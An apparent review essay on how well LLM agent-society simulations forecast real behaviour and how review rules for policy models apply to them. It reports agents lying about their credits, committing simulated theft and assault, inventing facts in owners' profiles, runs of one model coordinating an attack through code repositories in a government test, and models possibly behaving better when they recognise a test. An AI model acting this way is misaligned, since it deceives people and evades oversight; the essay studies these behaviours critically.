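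In early trials with simulated people, agents wrote rules for AI swarms, large groups of agents that work together. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed, probably since general statements are easy to approve. The researchers therefore had the agents divide a budget among four priorities, such as limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data, so that more money for one left less for the others.

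They then randomised the agents' instructions in 5,947 discussions and measured how closely the group's budget matched the budget each simulated person wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences on the four priorities)

If a person wants 40, 30, 20 and 10% and the group settles on 25% each, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80. Agents moved the budget closer to their person's wishes if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated their preferences in numbers or spoke later in the round. Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least. Two citizens with identical views could therefore have unequal influence if one had a better agent or gave it pushier instructions.

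The main test involved 746 Americans, who each went through three processes in random order. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, their own agent took their place. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. They rated the three processes 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1, respectively, on a ten-point scale. Anthis and colleagues report that using participants' own agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part directly, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

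The 68% comes from one of three satisfaction measures. The table gives each process's advantage over the single AI in standardised units, and the share of the gap that the agents closed.

| Measure | Own agent | Taking part directly | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Side-by-side comparison at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
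| Fairness of the procedure | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

The agents beat the single AI on every measure. But these figures all describe how people felt about the process, not whether the agents' budget resembles what the same people would have agreed on among themselves. No group of people discussed the budget together, and even in the direct discussion, each participant was the only human among AI agents. One participant felt that their agent had been "steamrolled".

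Participants' preferred budgets also shifted, by an average of 15.4 percentage points over a direct discussion and 13.9 points when the agent stood in. Some of this may be because people often answer the same question differently the second time. If the rest reflects real changes of mind, an agent briefed at the start is arguing for a position that its owner would partly have given up.

A comparison with human groups would be simple to run. Five people could agree on a budget, their five agents could do the same, and the researchers could measure the distance between the two results. The null model would be the average of the five starting budgets. If that average is closer to the human decision than the agents' result is, the agents' discussion adds nothing to the forecast.

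Similarly, simulated citizens may change their opinions without exchanging any arguments. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) finds, in a Korean policy setting, that a simulation can look like a deliberation without its agents matching the population's opinions or influencing one another. Researchers can test for influence by having each agent reconsider alone. If as many agents change position as after a debate, the debate was not the cause.

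### Five towns with different language models

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) claims that an agent's safety depends on the society around it as well as on its own language model. The paper describes simulated towns run by Emergence AI, a company that builds AI agents, in which agents had no set task beyond survival and their assigned roles. Each town had ten agents, more than 40 locations, over 120 tools, a constitution and a town hall where a 70% vote could change the rules or remove an agent. Agents lost energy over time and died if it ran out. Some tools let agents commit theft, assault and arson, which the rules prohibited.

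Four towns ran for 15 days on one language model each, and a fifth mixed all four models.

| Language model | Survivors in its own town | Actions that broke the law, own town | Actions that broke the law, mixed town | Confirmed lies, own town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 0.04% | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | 0.4% | 4 |
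| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0 |

Three agents survived in the mixed town. The Claude town had no crime and passed many laws, but it also had the most confirmed lies, typically from agents that begged for credits while the town's ledger showed they still had some. To find these lies, the researchers had a language model flag suspicious statements, then checked the flags against the ledger and logs. Outside the Claude town, most flags failed that check.

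A reader can't tell how repeatable the five outcomes are. Akkil and colleagues write that they ran each set-up several times and that the overall character of each town stayed the same, but they don't give the number of runs and report only one representative run per town. Hyland-Wood and colleagues, who rebuilt the town from the released material, describe the original as a single run per model. The released logs cover only the representative runs, so they can't resolve this discrepancy.

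Results from the rebuilt town varied widely between runs. Hyland-Wood and colleagues carried out 79 main runs, all with a Grok model because the original Grok town had been so violent. In one set of five runs with the same rules, the agents committed 123, 89, 13, 33 and 2 crimes, so a single run could have suggested either a crime wave or a peaceful town.

Their work also casts doubt on the obvious explanation of the Grok result, that violence destroyed the town. According to the original logs, the agents seem to have died because they ran out of energy, some while they still had credits to buy more. In the rebuilt version, one of three towns with no crime also collapsed because its agents ran out of energy. The original collapse was therefore probably attributed to the wrong cause, as happened with the invented bridge and hospital.

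In the rebuilt town, an agent called Anchor, whose profile told it to create "productive conflict", committed 90% of the crimes in one study and 86% in the next. Grok's rate fell from 4.6% to 0.4% in the mixed town, which Akkil and colleagues use as part of their evidence that a peaceful society calms violent agents. Grok's agents may have behaved better partly because Gemini played Anchor there, so none of them had that profile. The profile is not the whole explanation, because at least one other character also broke the law often in the all-Grok town. A fair comparison would give each model every profile in turn and repeat each arrangement many times.

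The rebuilt town doesn't independently confirm the original either, because Hyland-Wood and colleagues calibrated it to turn violent. The original program is not public and the original Grok model is no longer available, so they used a newer one and adjusted the economy and the rewards for crime until they got that result.

The researchers used the town to test penalties. When victims could report crimes from anywhere, the agent Anchor received 54 of the 57 penalties. Across all the penalties, the penalized agent usually offended again within one simulated hour. Research on people finds that the certainty of being caught deters crime, but a penalty may not deter an agent whose instructions still tell it to seek conflict. This evidence comes from one model and essentially one character, and the researchers also designed the alternative to penalties, a system that blocks forbidden actions before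 they happen. Still, a regulator who plans to fine or suspend misbehaving AI agents should find out whether the penalty changes the agents' instructions.

### Agents that work for real people

Observing deployed agents adds real owners and real consequences, which the simulated towns lack. In June 2026, 239 residents of a temporary community in California each brought an AI agent to a four-week trial. *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Huxiu, describes how the agents looked for residents with matching needs, such as someone who wanted help with a design and someone who could give it. The two residents' agents then compared notes, and if both judged the match good, they suggested that their owners meet. The report's title puts the number of successful matches at 147.

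The agents in California found 9,688 possible matches and suggested 572 meetings. Both people accepted in 147 cases, and people turned down or ignored the other three quarters or so. The agents also wrote 469 posts on a public forum and drafted a charter for themselves. Agents in Emergence World have no human owners who can reject their proposals, as the owners in California did with most of them.

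Some of the problems would have been hard to foresee in a simulation. Two forum replies that appeared to come from different agents came from the same account. One agent proposed selling packaged versions of the forum's discussions, and others objected. Some agents put invented facts in the profiles they wrote for their owners. A typical simulated society can't produce the confusion over identity or the invented facts, because it gives each agent one fixed identity and a profile that is true by definition.

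The trial had no comparison group of residents without agents, so it gives no estimate of how many of the 147 pairs would have met anyway in a small community over four weeks. The participants had also chosen to live in an experimental community and to bring an agent, and the agents of people who distrust the technology may need to behave quite differently.

### Results with an expiry date

A simulation can match reality more closely when its agents represent AI systems than when they represent people, because the simulated and deployed agents can share a language model, a prompt and a set of tools. A planner who simulates a household can only approximate it. But a company can replace a language model overnight, while household preferences change slowly.

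Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a case in which behaviour differed greatly between models. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found that runs of one model had coordinated and interfered through public code repositories during a test. In replays of the incident, that model began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for newer Claude models. A forecast based on the older model would have overstated the danger from the newer models more than sixfold. The newer models may also have learned about the incident in training, in which case the replays make them look safer than they are.

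The tools available to agents also affect what they do. In one version of the rebuilt town, each type of crime had a limit, and when the agents in one run reached the limit for intimidation, they turned to punching. A forecast that covered only intimidation would have missed this change. New tools can similarly change real agents' behavior in ways a forecast misses, as when a shopping agent that could only send messages gains the ability to pay.

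Incentives can change too. Crime brought no material gain in the original Emergence World, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues added a reward for it. In a real market, a business that learns how strongly shopping agents favour the first offer will send its offers faster, and the advantage will shrink as its competitors do the same.

Users adapt in similar ways. Once people learn that a talkative agent has more influence over a budget, many will ask for one, and the gain will largely cancel out. The average effect that Anthis and colleagues measured holds for a population of users who don't know about it.

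A conclusion that rests on a fixed rule should last longer than one that rests on how a model tends to behave. If the software refuses payments above $500 without the owner's approval, a new language model can't make them, although it may try to split them into smaller ones. When a result depends on the model's behavior, researchers can estimate how long it will last by running the same simulation on several successive versions of the model. A bias that persists through four versions is more likely to appear in the fifth than a bias found in only one.

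Frequent model releases also allow a simulation to be tested often. A marketplace could simulate the next three months with the model version it is about to introduce, store the forecast, and later compare it with its own transaction logs. The null model would be a forecast of no change from the previous quarter. A marketplace that did this with every release could build a record of forecasts and outcomes within two or three years, whereas UrbanSim's developers have to wait ten years for each new census.

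## Review rules for models used in public decisions

A record of past forecasts helps a government only if someone must check it before the government relies on a new forecast. Several institutions have rules or advice on how to judge a model before it informs a decision. They wrote most of it for models of land, traffic and public spending, and little of it has legal force.

### Advice on land-change models

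The US Geological Survey and NASA asked the National Research Council, a scientific adviser to the US government, to review land-change models and suggest how to test them. The resulting report, *Advancing Land Change Modeling* (2014), recommends four kinds of check.

- *Sources of uncertainty.* Modellers list what could be wrong with the data, the parameters and the structure of the model. They also check whether the past was steady enough to extrapolate. If a region's rate of deforestation has swung up and down for decades, it has no "business as usual" to continue.
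- *Sensitivity analysis.* Modellers change the inputs and watch the output that matters for the decision. In a comparison of seven carbon maps, uncertainty about how much carbon the forest held mattered much more than uncertainty about where people would clear it.
- *Pattern validation.* Modellers compare three maps, as Pontius's team did, and also test a naive rival. Random guessing is too easy to beat, so the committee suggests a rival with one sensible idea, such as clearing the edges of the forest first.
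- *Structural validation.* Modellers look for evidence that the processes in the model are the real ones. One method is to check several unlike results at once, such as land cover, incomes and the number of farmers with a second job, because a wrong model is less likely to get them all right.

The committee rejects universal pass marks, such as 85% agreement between the simulated and real maps. A forecast of no change would pass wherever little land changes. Modellers do not have to follow this advice.

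### Rules for travel models

The main US guide to validating travel models is the Federal Highway Administration's *Travel Model Validation and Reasonableness Checking Manual* (2010). It advises agencies to write a validation plan listing the tests, data and budget. Agencies then check the inputs, each component and the whole model, test how the model responds to changes, and document the limits within which it is valid. An earlier survey of metropolitan planning agencies found that they lacked independent data for such tests.

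The tests used to validate a model should depend on how it will be used. Planning a highway expansion calls for different checks from analysing a policy, according to the manual's chapter on validation plans, so one model may need several validations. The chapter on documentation recommends recording the highest and lowest input values used in development. If a city built its model on parking charges of up to $20 a day, users could see from this record that testing a $60 charge goes beyond the evidence.

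Modellers in this field use the word *validation* loosely. The chapter on later checks describes an agency that builds a model from a 1997 survey and "validates" it against traffic in 2002 and 2007, possibly adjusting the model each time to fit better, which is calibration. *Model calibration and validation*, an online guide for travel modellers, also describes models that reproduce today's traffic closely but respond too weakly to change to be of any use in analysing it.

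The manual is guidance, but a related regulation in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) is binding. US planners must show that certain transport plans are consistent with their state's plan for cleaner air. For the emissions estimates, the regulation requires them to validate their travel models against traffic counts from a base year no more than ten years old, check the forecasts for reasonableness, and discuss their methods with other agencies.

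Planners in the Washington, DC region work with both kinds of rule. The regional council's *Year 2014 Validation of TPB's Ver2.3 Travel Demand Model* (MWCOG, 2019) calls the federal manual one of the most definitive references. MWCOG (2026) compared a newer model with traffic counts, transit ridership, a travel survey and census data, using 2018 as the base year. The ten-year rule would allow that base year until 2028. A model can pass this kind of test and still forecast badly, as happened with the Florida bridge.

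Fehr & Peers' *Model Assessment Criteria for CEQA* (2025), a consultancy's memo on California's environmental reviews, quotes guidance that a model should respond to the policies it is supposed to evaluate. Under the same guidance, standard validation is "necessary, but not sufficient" for forecasts about a single project. Fehr & Peers' *Travel Forecasting Model Suitability for Environmental Impact Analysis* (2022) describes these as high expectations that models have difficulty meeting.

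### The UK's AQuA Book

*The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025) is the UK government's single guide to analytical quality assurance (AQuA), covering all its analysis from spreadsheets to AI. Its first edition appeared in 2015, after a review of the government's models. "Shall" marks a requirement, and "should" marks a recommendation that staff must either follow or explain not following.

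Every analysis needs four roles. The *commissioner* asks the question, such as how a new rule would affect online fraud, and accepts the answer as fit for purpose. The *analyst* builds the model and tests it. The *assurer* reviews those tests and runs more if necessary. The *approver* examines the work of both the analyst and the assurer and signs it off. On a small job one person can hold several roles, but the analyst and the assurer must be different people.

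The amount of checking depends on the risk. A new method needs more checking than a familiar one, and so does an analysis that would greatly affect the public or be the main basis for a decision. An agent society used as the only evidence for a national rule would need the most checking because it meets all three conditions. If the risk of error remains high, the department should consider dropping the analysis or, if it must go ahead, make sure the commissioner fully understands the risk.

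For AI and other models whose workings nobody can inspect, analysts should consider setting aside some data for a final test and adding automatic checks for unexpected behaviour. Any analysis can also have a "sunset date", after which nobody should use it. Departments should publish a list of their most important models at least once a year. They can leave out a model if people might change their behaviour after learning about it, as fraudsters might if they learned which frauds a simulation missed.

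The book defines validation as checking that an analysis suits its users and its purpose. Comparing the results with independent sources is an optional check. A department could therefore meet the requirements with a simulation that nobody had compared with real behaviour, provided the assurer and the approver accepted it.

### The ODD protocol

ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details) is the standard format for describing agent-based models. Volker Grimm and colleagues proposed it in 2006, and the National Research Council reported in 2014 that it was in wide use.

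The overview gives the model's purpose, the kinds of agent and the order of events in each step. The design concepts cover what agents can sense, how they interact, where chance enters, and which results emerge instead of following directly from the rules. The details give the starting conditions, the input data and every sub-model. The description should be complete enough for another team to rebuild the model.

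In an agent society, the sub-model that picks each action is a language model. A researcher can list the prompts and settings, but nobody can rebuild the language model from a description. ODD also contains no test of the model, so a modeller can follow it fully and still be documenting a wrong model.

The table shows who applies each set of rules.

| Rules | Who checks | Do they bind? |
|---|---|---|
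| National Research Council advice | Journal reviewers and funders, if they choose | No |
| Federal Highway Administration manual | The planning agency, sometimes with outside reviewers | No |
| Federal air-quality rule | Other agencies, through consultation | Yes, for the emissions estimates it covers |
| AQuA Book | An assurer and an approver | Partly: "shall" items are requirements within government |
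| ODD | Journal reviewers and readers | No |

### What sustained use took in Oregon

A public agency may rely on a model for decades after its first review. Oregon's transport department began building models that link land use, the economy and traffic in the late 1990s, partly to study the effects of limits on urban growth. Donnelly, Upton and Knudson (2018), two of whom worked for the department, describe this work in *Oregon's Transportation and Land Use Model Integration Program*. Part of the early work, on Eugene-Springfield, became UrbanSim.

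The program cost $9.1 million. Slightly less than a third went to building models, and a larger share went to data such as travel surveys. Two employees also each spent about half their time on it for two decades, equivalent to one full-time employee. *Mainstreaming transportation and land use modeling within Oregon DOT* (McCahill, 2018) attributes the program's success to committed staff, attention to the agency's needs and the ability to adapt.

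A panel of six or seven international experts reviewed the work, and most of them stayed for the whole program. They advised on the design from the beginning and held the team to their recommendations. This gave the department far more expertise than a single review would have, but reviewers who help design a model are less independent when they judge it.

The team tried to run the statewide model from a past year but failed because it lacked good historical data on land prices and land consumption. It instead tested the model on five invented scenarios, including different rates of economic growth, the collapse of a highway bridge and tolls on the main interstate. Donnelly and colleagues write that the failure did not reduce confidence in the model. It should at least have limited the claims anyone made, because scenarios test whether a model reacts sensibly but don't measure its error.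 The scenarios did show that some settings made no difference to the fit in the base year but changed how the model behaved over time. The team concluded that validation would have to continue for as long as the department used the model.

The model's most influential use came in 2004, after engineers discovered that a design flaw could crack dozens of bridges. The department could not afford to repair them all, so its modellers simulated how weight limits and closures would affect jobs and the state's economy. They had expected to recommend repairing interstate bridges first, but the results supported starting with bridges whose loss would cut off particular communities. This plan would cost half as much, and the model estimated that it would avoid 90% of the economic damage, though nobody can observe what would have happened without repairs.

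Managers also turned away projects that didn't suit the model. The questions changed from urban growth in 1998 to climate change and fuel scarcity in 2010 and automated vehicles in 2017. The team eventually adopted a method close to Lee's advice to build small models, starting with the simplest version that might work and improving it in rounds of four to twelve weeks. By then its system was already large, with so many interacting settings that the team spoke of a "parameter storm".

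### Emergency planners and a simulated graduation

The best-documented use of an agent society by officials comes from a university's emergency-preparedness team. The team had previously planned from experience, starting with a discussion of the previous year's plan. Li, Das and Shirado (2025), in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice*, worked with five of the team's officials for 16 months and built five versions of a simulation.

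| Version | Agents | What it simulated | The officials' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Students reacting online to a lockdown message | Doubted it, because they had no data to check it against |
| 2 | 500 | Students leaving a simplified stadium | Listed what was missing, such as aisles and volunteers |
| 3 | 3,000 | Evacuation of the real stadium in severe weather | Used recordings to train volunteers |
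| 4 | About 13,000 | The ordinary end of a graduation, with families | Agreed that it matched their experience |
| 5 | About 13,000 | Evacuations for bad weather and a bomb threat | Changed training and procedures |

The officials trusted the simulation once they could compare it with something familiar. One said that the simulated ordinary exit "mirrored" the 20 minutes they see at every ceremony, and after that the officials were willing to look at emergencies. Faulty versions also helped by reminding officials of things they hadn't mentioned in interviews. When all the agents walked at the same speed, one official asked about people with disabilities. Another pointed out that every graduate might bring at least two relatives.

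In the fifth version, opening an unused exit cut the time it took 80% of the crowd to leave by 23%, while moving the volunteers made little difference. The officials sent the exit proposal for a feasibility review. They adopted two changes within their own authority: separate procedures for different emergencies, and training for volunteers to direct distant groups as well as nearby ones.

The officials trusted the simulation more than the evidence justified. They used recordings of the third version to train volunteers before anyone had compared it with a real ceremony. That version contained no families, but families and friends made up more than half of the crowd, and the worst congestion formed near their seats. The researchers built the fourth version after watching the 2025 ceremony, and the officials judged the match by eye, which is closer to calibration than validation. Zhao and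 colleagues, a team that also included Shirado, later compared simulated graduation crowds with footage and found a poor match in walking direction.

Li and colleagues present the simulation as an aid to discussion and training, not as a forecast, and acknowledge that they did not test whether the changes make anyone safer. They expect the approach to work best where officials can observe a recurring event and change something about it, such as staffing during transit disruptions or hospital bed allocation.

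### The Social Simulation Audit Card

New rules for AI agents usually lack a familiar event like the yearly graduation, so it is harder to judge how useful a simulation of them is. Ye and colleagues propose a form, the Social Simulation Audit Card, that researchers fill in for one claim at a time. The form is used to test whether a result is robust, and any conclusion about human behaviour would also need validation against outside data.

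An invented example shows how the card works. A team simulates a market in which 200 AI agents buy from 50 AI agents that sell. Some sellers take payment and send nothing. The team adds a rule that each agent must begin a conversation by disclosing that it is an AI and whom it works for. Fraud falls from 10% of sales to 8%, and the team announces that disclosure cuts fraud by 20%.

1. *State the claim.* The team writes that the rule lowers the share of fraudulent sales in this market by about 20%, and marks this as a policy claim. The size of the reduction is what has to survive the audit.
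2. *Map the changes.* The team lists what it could alter, whether each item is a design or a wording change, and whether it is relevant to the claim. A relevant change represents a condition that could differ between real markets, such as the sellers' language model. An irrelevant one is an accident of programming, such as the order in which agents take turns. The layout of the sellers' instructions is relevant here, since the sellers represent deployed AI systems.
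3. *Register the audit.* Before seeing any results, the team records the versions it will run, the language models and the pass mark. The claim survives a change if the whole 95% interval for the reduction lies between 10% and 30%. Eight versions, each with 30 runs under the rule and 30 without it, take 480 runs.
4. *Report sensitivity.* The team gives the size of the reduction in every version, with its interval, because statistical significance alone doesn't show that the claim survived.
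5. *Scope the conclusion.* The team chooses one of four verdicts: robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive or inconclusive.

The results, also invented, might look like this.

| Version | Relevant to the claim? | Reduction in fraud (95% interval) | Does the claim survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 20% (15 to 25) | Yes |
| Agents take turns in random order | No | 19% (14 to 24) | Yes |
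| Past sales shown as a table, not as sentences | No | 18% (12 to 24) | Yes |
| Sellers' instructions written as a list | Yes | 16% (11 to 21) | Yes |
| Second language model | Yes | 17% (11 to 23) | Yes |
| Third language model | Yes | 2% (−5 to 9) | No |
| Disclosure notice in legal wording | Yes | 13% (6 to 20) | Undecided |
| Sellers can lie about whom they work for | Yes | 3% (−3 to 9) | No |

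The verdict is scope-limited. The team can report that disclosure cut simulated fraud by 16% to 20% with two of three language models when sellers could not lie in the notice. It needs more runs to determine the effect of the legal wording, and it should list what it did not test, such as repeat customers and sellers who adapt to the rule. If showing past sales as a table had eliminated the reduction, the verdict would have been implementation-sensitive, and the team would have had no finding about disclosure.

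Ye and colleagues fill in the card for their own experiments. They rate a claim of stable cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as implementation-sensitive, because changing the layout of the persona could overturn it. They rate a claim about echo chambers on the simulated social network as scope-limited, because the echo chambers depended on how clustered the network was at the start. Changing who held the best-connected accounts affected only how strong the echo chambers were. About 76% of interactions stayed within one side when supporters of regulation held those accounts, compared with 69% when opponents did.

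Even a completed card gives no evidence about a real market. If one in a thousand real sales is fraudulent, cutting fraud by 20% would prevent two frauds in every 10,000 sales, but the simulation cannot establish the real fraud rate or the size of the reduction.

### What the older rules cover and miss

Much of the card also appears in the older guidance. A department that applied all of that guidance to the simulated market would define the simulation's purpose, plan the tests in advance, vary the inputs, compare the result with a simple rival forecast, ask an independent colleague to check the work and document the simulation's limits. It could still miss problems specific to language models.

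Under the Government Analysis Function's guidance, staff keep a record of versions and check any change to the analysis. This works when staff make the changes themselves, but a company can alter a hosted language model without disclosing the update or changing the model's name. The recommended automatic checks could catch this if the department reran a fixed set of prompts before each use and compared the answers with stored ones. The ten-year limit on base years for travel models would be far too long for a market of AI agents, whose language models may be replaced several times a year.

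The older rules only partly cover prompts. The department would store prompts with its code, and the ODD protocol has a place for them. But sensitivity analysis usually means changing numbers, and a prompt's wording can affect the results as much, so the rules need to explicitly require testing alternative wordings.

Leakage is harder to control. The National Research Council advises calibrating a model on one period and testing it on a later one, and the AQuA Book recommends keeping test data separate. Both safeguards depend on knowing what data the model was trained on. The AQuA Book also advises analysts to assess the data behind pre-trained models, but a department that rents a language model usually can't inspect its training text. It would have to test the model on events after the training ended or on unpublished data. In the fraud example, the agents might also recognise a test of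 honesty and behave better than they would with real customers.

Under older rules, reviewers can detect an error that all the agents share only if someone compares the simulation with outside data. Separating the analyst from the assurer may not help if both use the same language model, because the model may repeat its error when the assurer asks whether the simulated sellers behave realistically. The assurer should check the simulation against records of real trades or, until those exist, at least use a different language model.

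### Would heavy requirements favour guesswork?

Officials have to make decisions even when they don't have a good model. If a simulation needs months of review, a busy department may go with a hunch, which needs none. The university's emergency planners had relied on experience and discussion before the simulation. If a rule had required a successful backcast, the Oregon department could not have used its model to rank the bridges and might have kept to its first idea of repairing the interstates. The cost of review is also a concern, especially for small laboratories.

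Review requirements can grow with the stakes, as they do in Ye and colleagues' audits. The AQuA Book also allows for urgent work when the need for an answer outweighs the risk of poor quality. An official could have used Oregon's ranking of bridges while treating the 90% figure as a rough guess.

The number of language model calls an audit needs also depends on the size of the simulation. If each run of the simulated market took 450 decisions, as in Ye and colleagues' social network, the 480 runs would take 216,000 calls, fewer than the 275,000 for one large run of *SocioVerse2*. Auditing a simulation as large as that *SocioVerse2* run with 480 runs would take about 132 million calls, so its builders would have to test a smaller version first and then check whether the result changes with scale.

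People know that a colleague's hunch may be wrong, but they may mistake a simulated result such as "a 20% cut in fraud" for a measurement and stop discussing the decision. If nobody has checked the figure, the department is still relying on intuition, including the programmer's intuition about how to write the prompts.

The objection is reasonable where a review rule holds the simulation to a standard that the alternative never has to meet. A department can reduce this imbalance by testing both. Before the simulation runs, officials write down their own estimate of how much the disclosure rule will reduce fraud. Once the disclosure rule is in force, the department compares both estimates with the best available evidence of its effect, such as the difference between markets that adopted it and similar ones that did not. After doing this for a dozen rules, the department would have some idea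 whether its simulations predict better than its staff.
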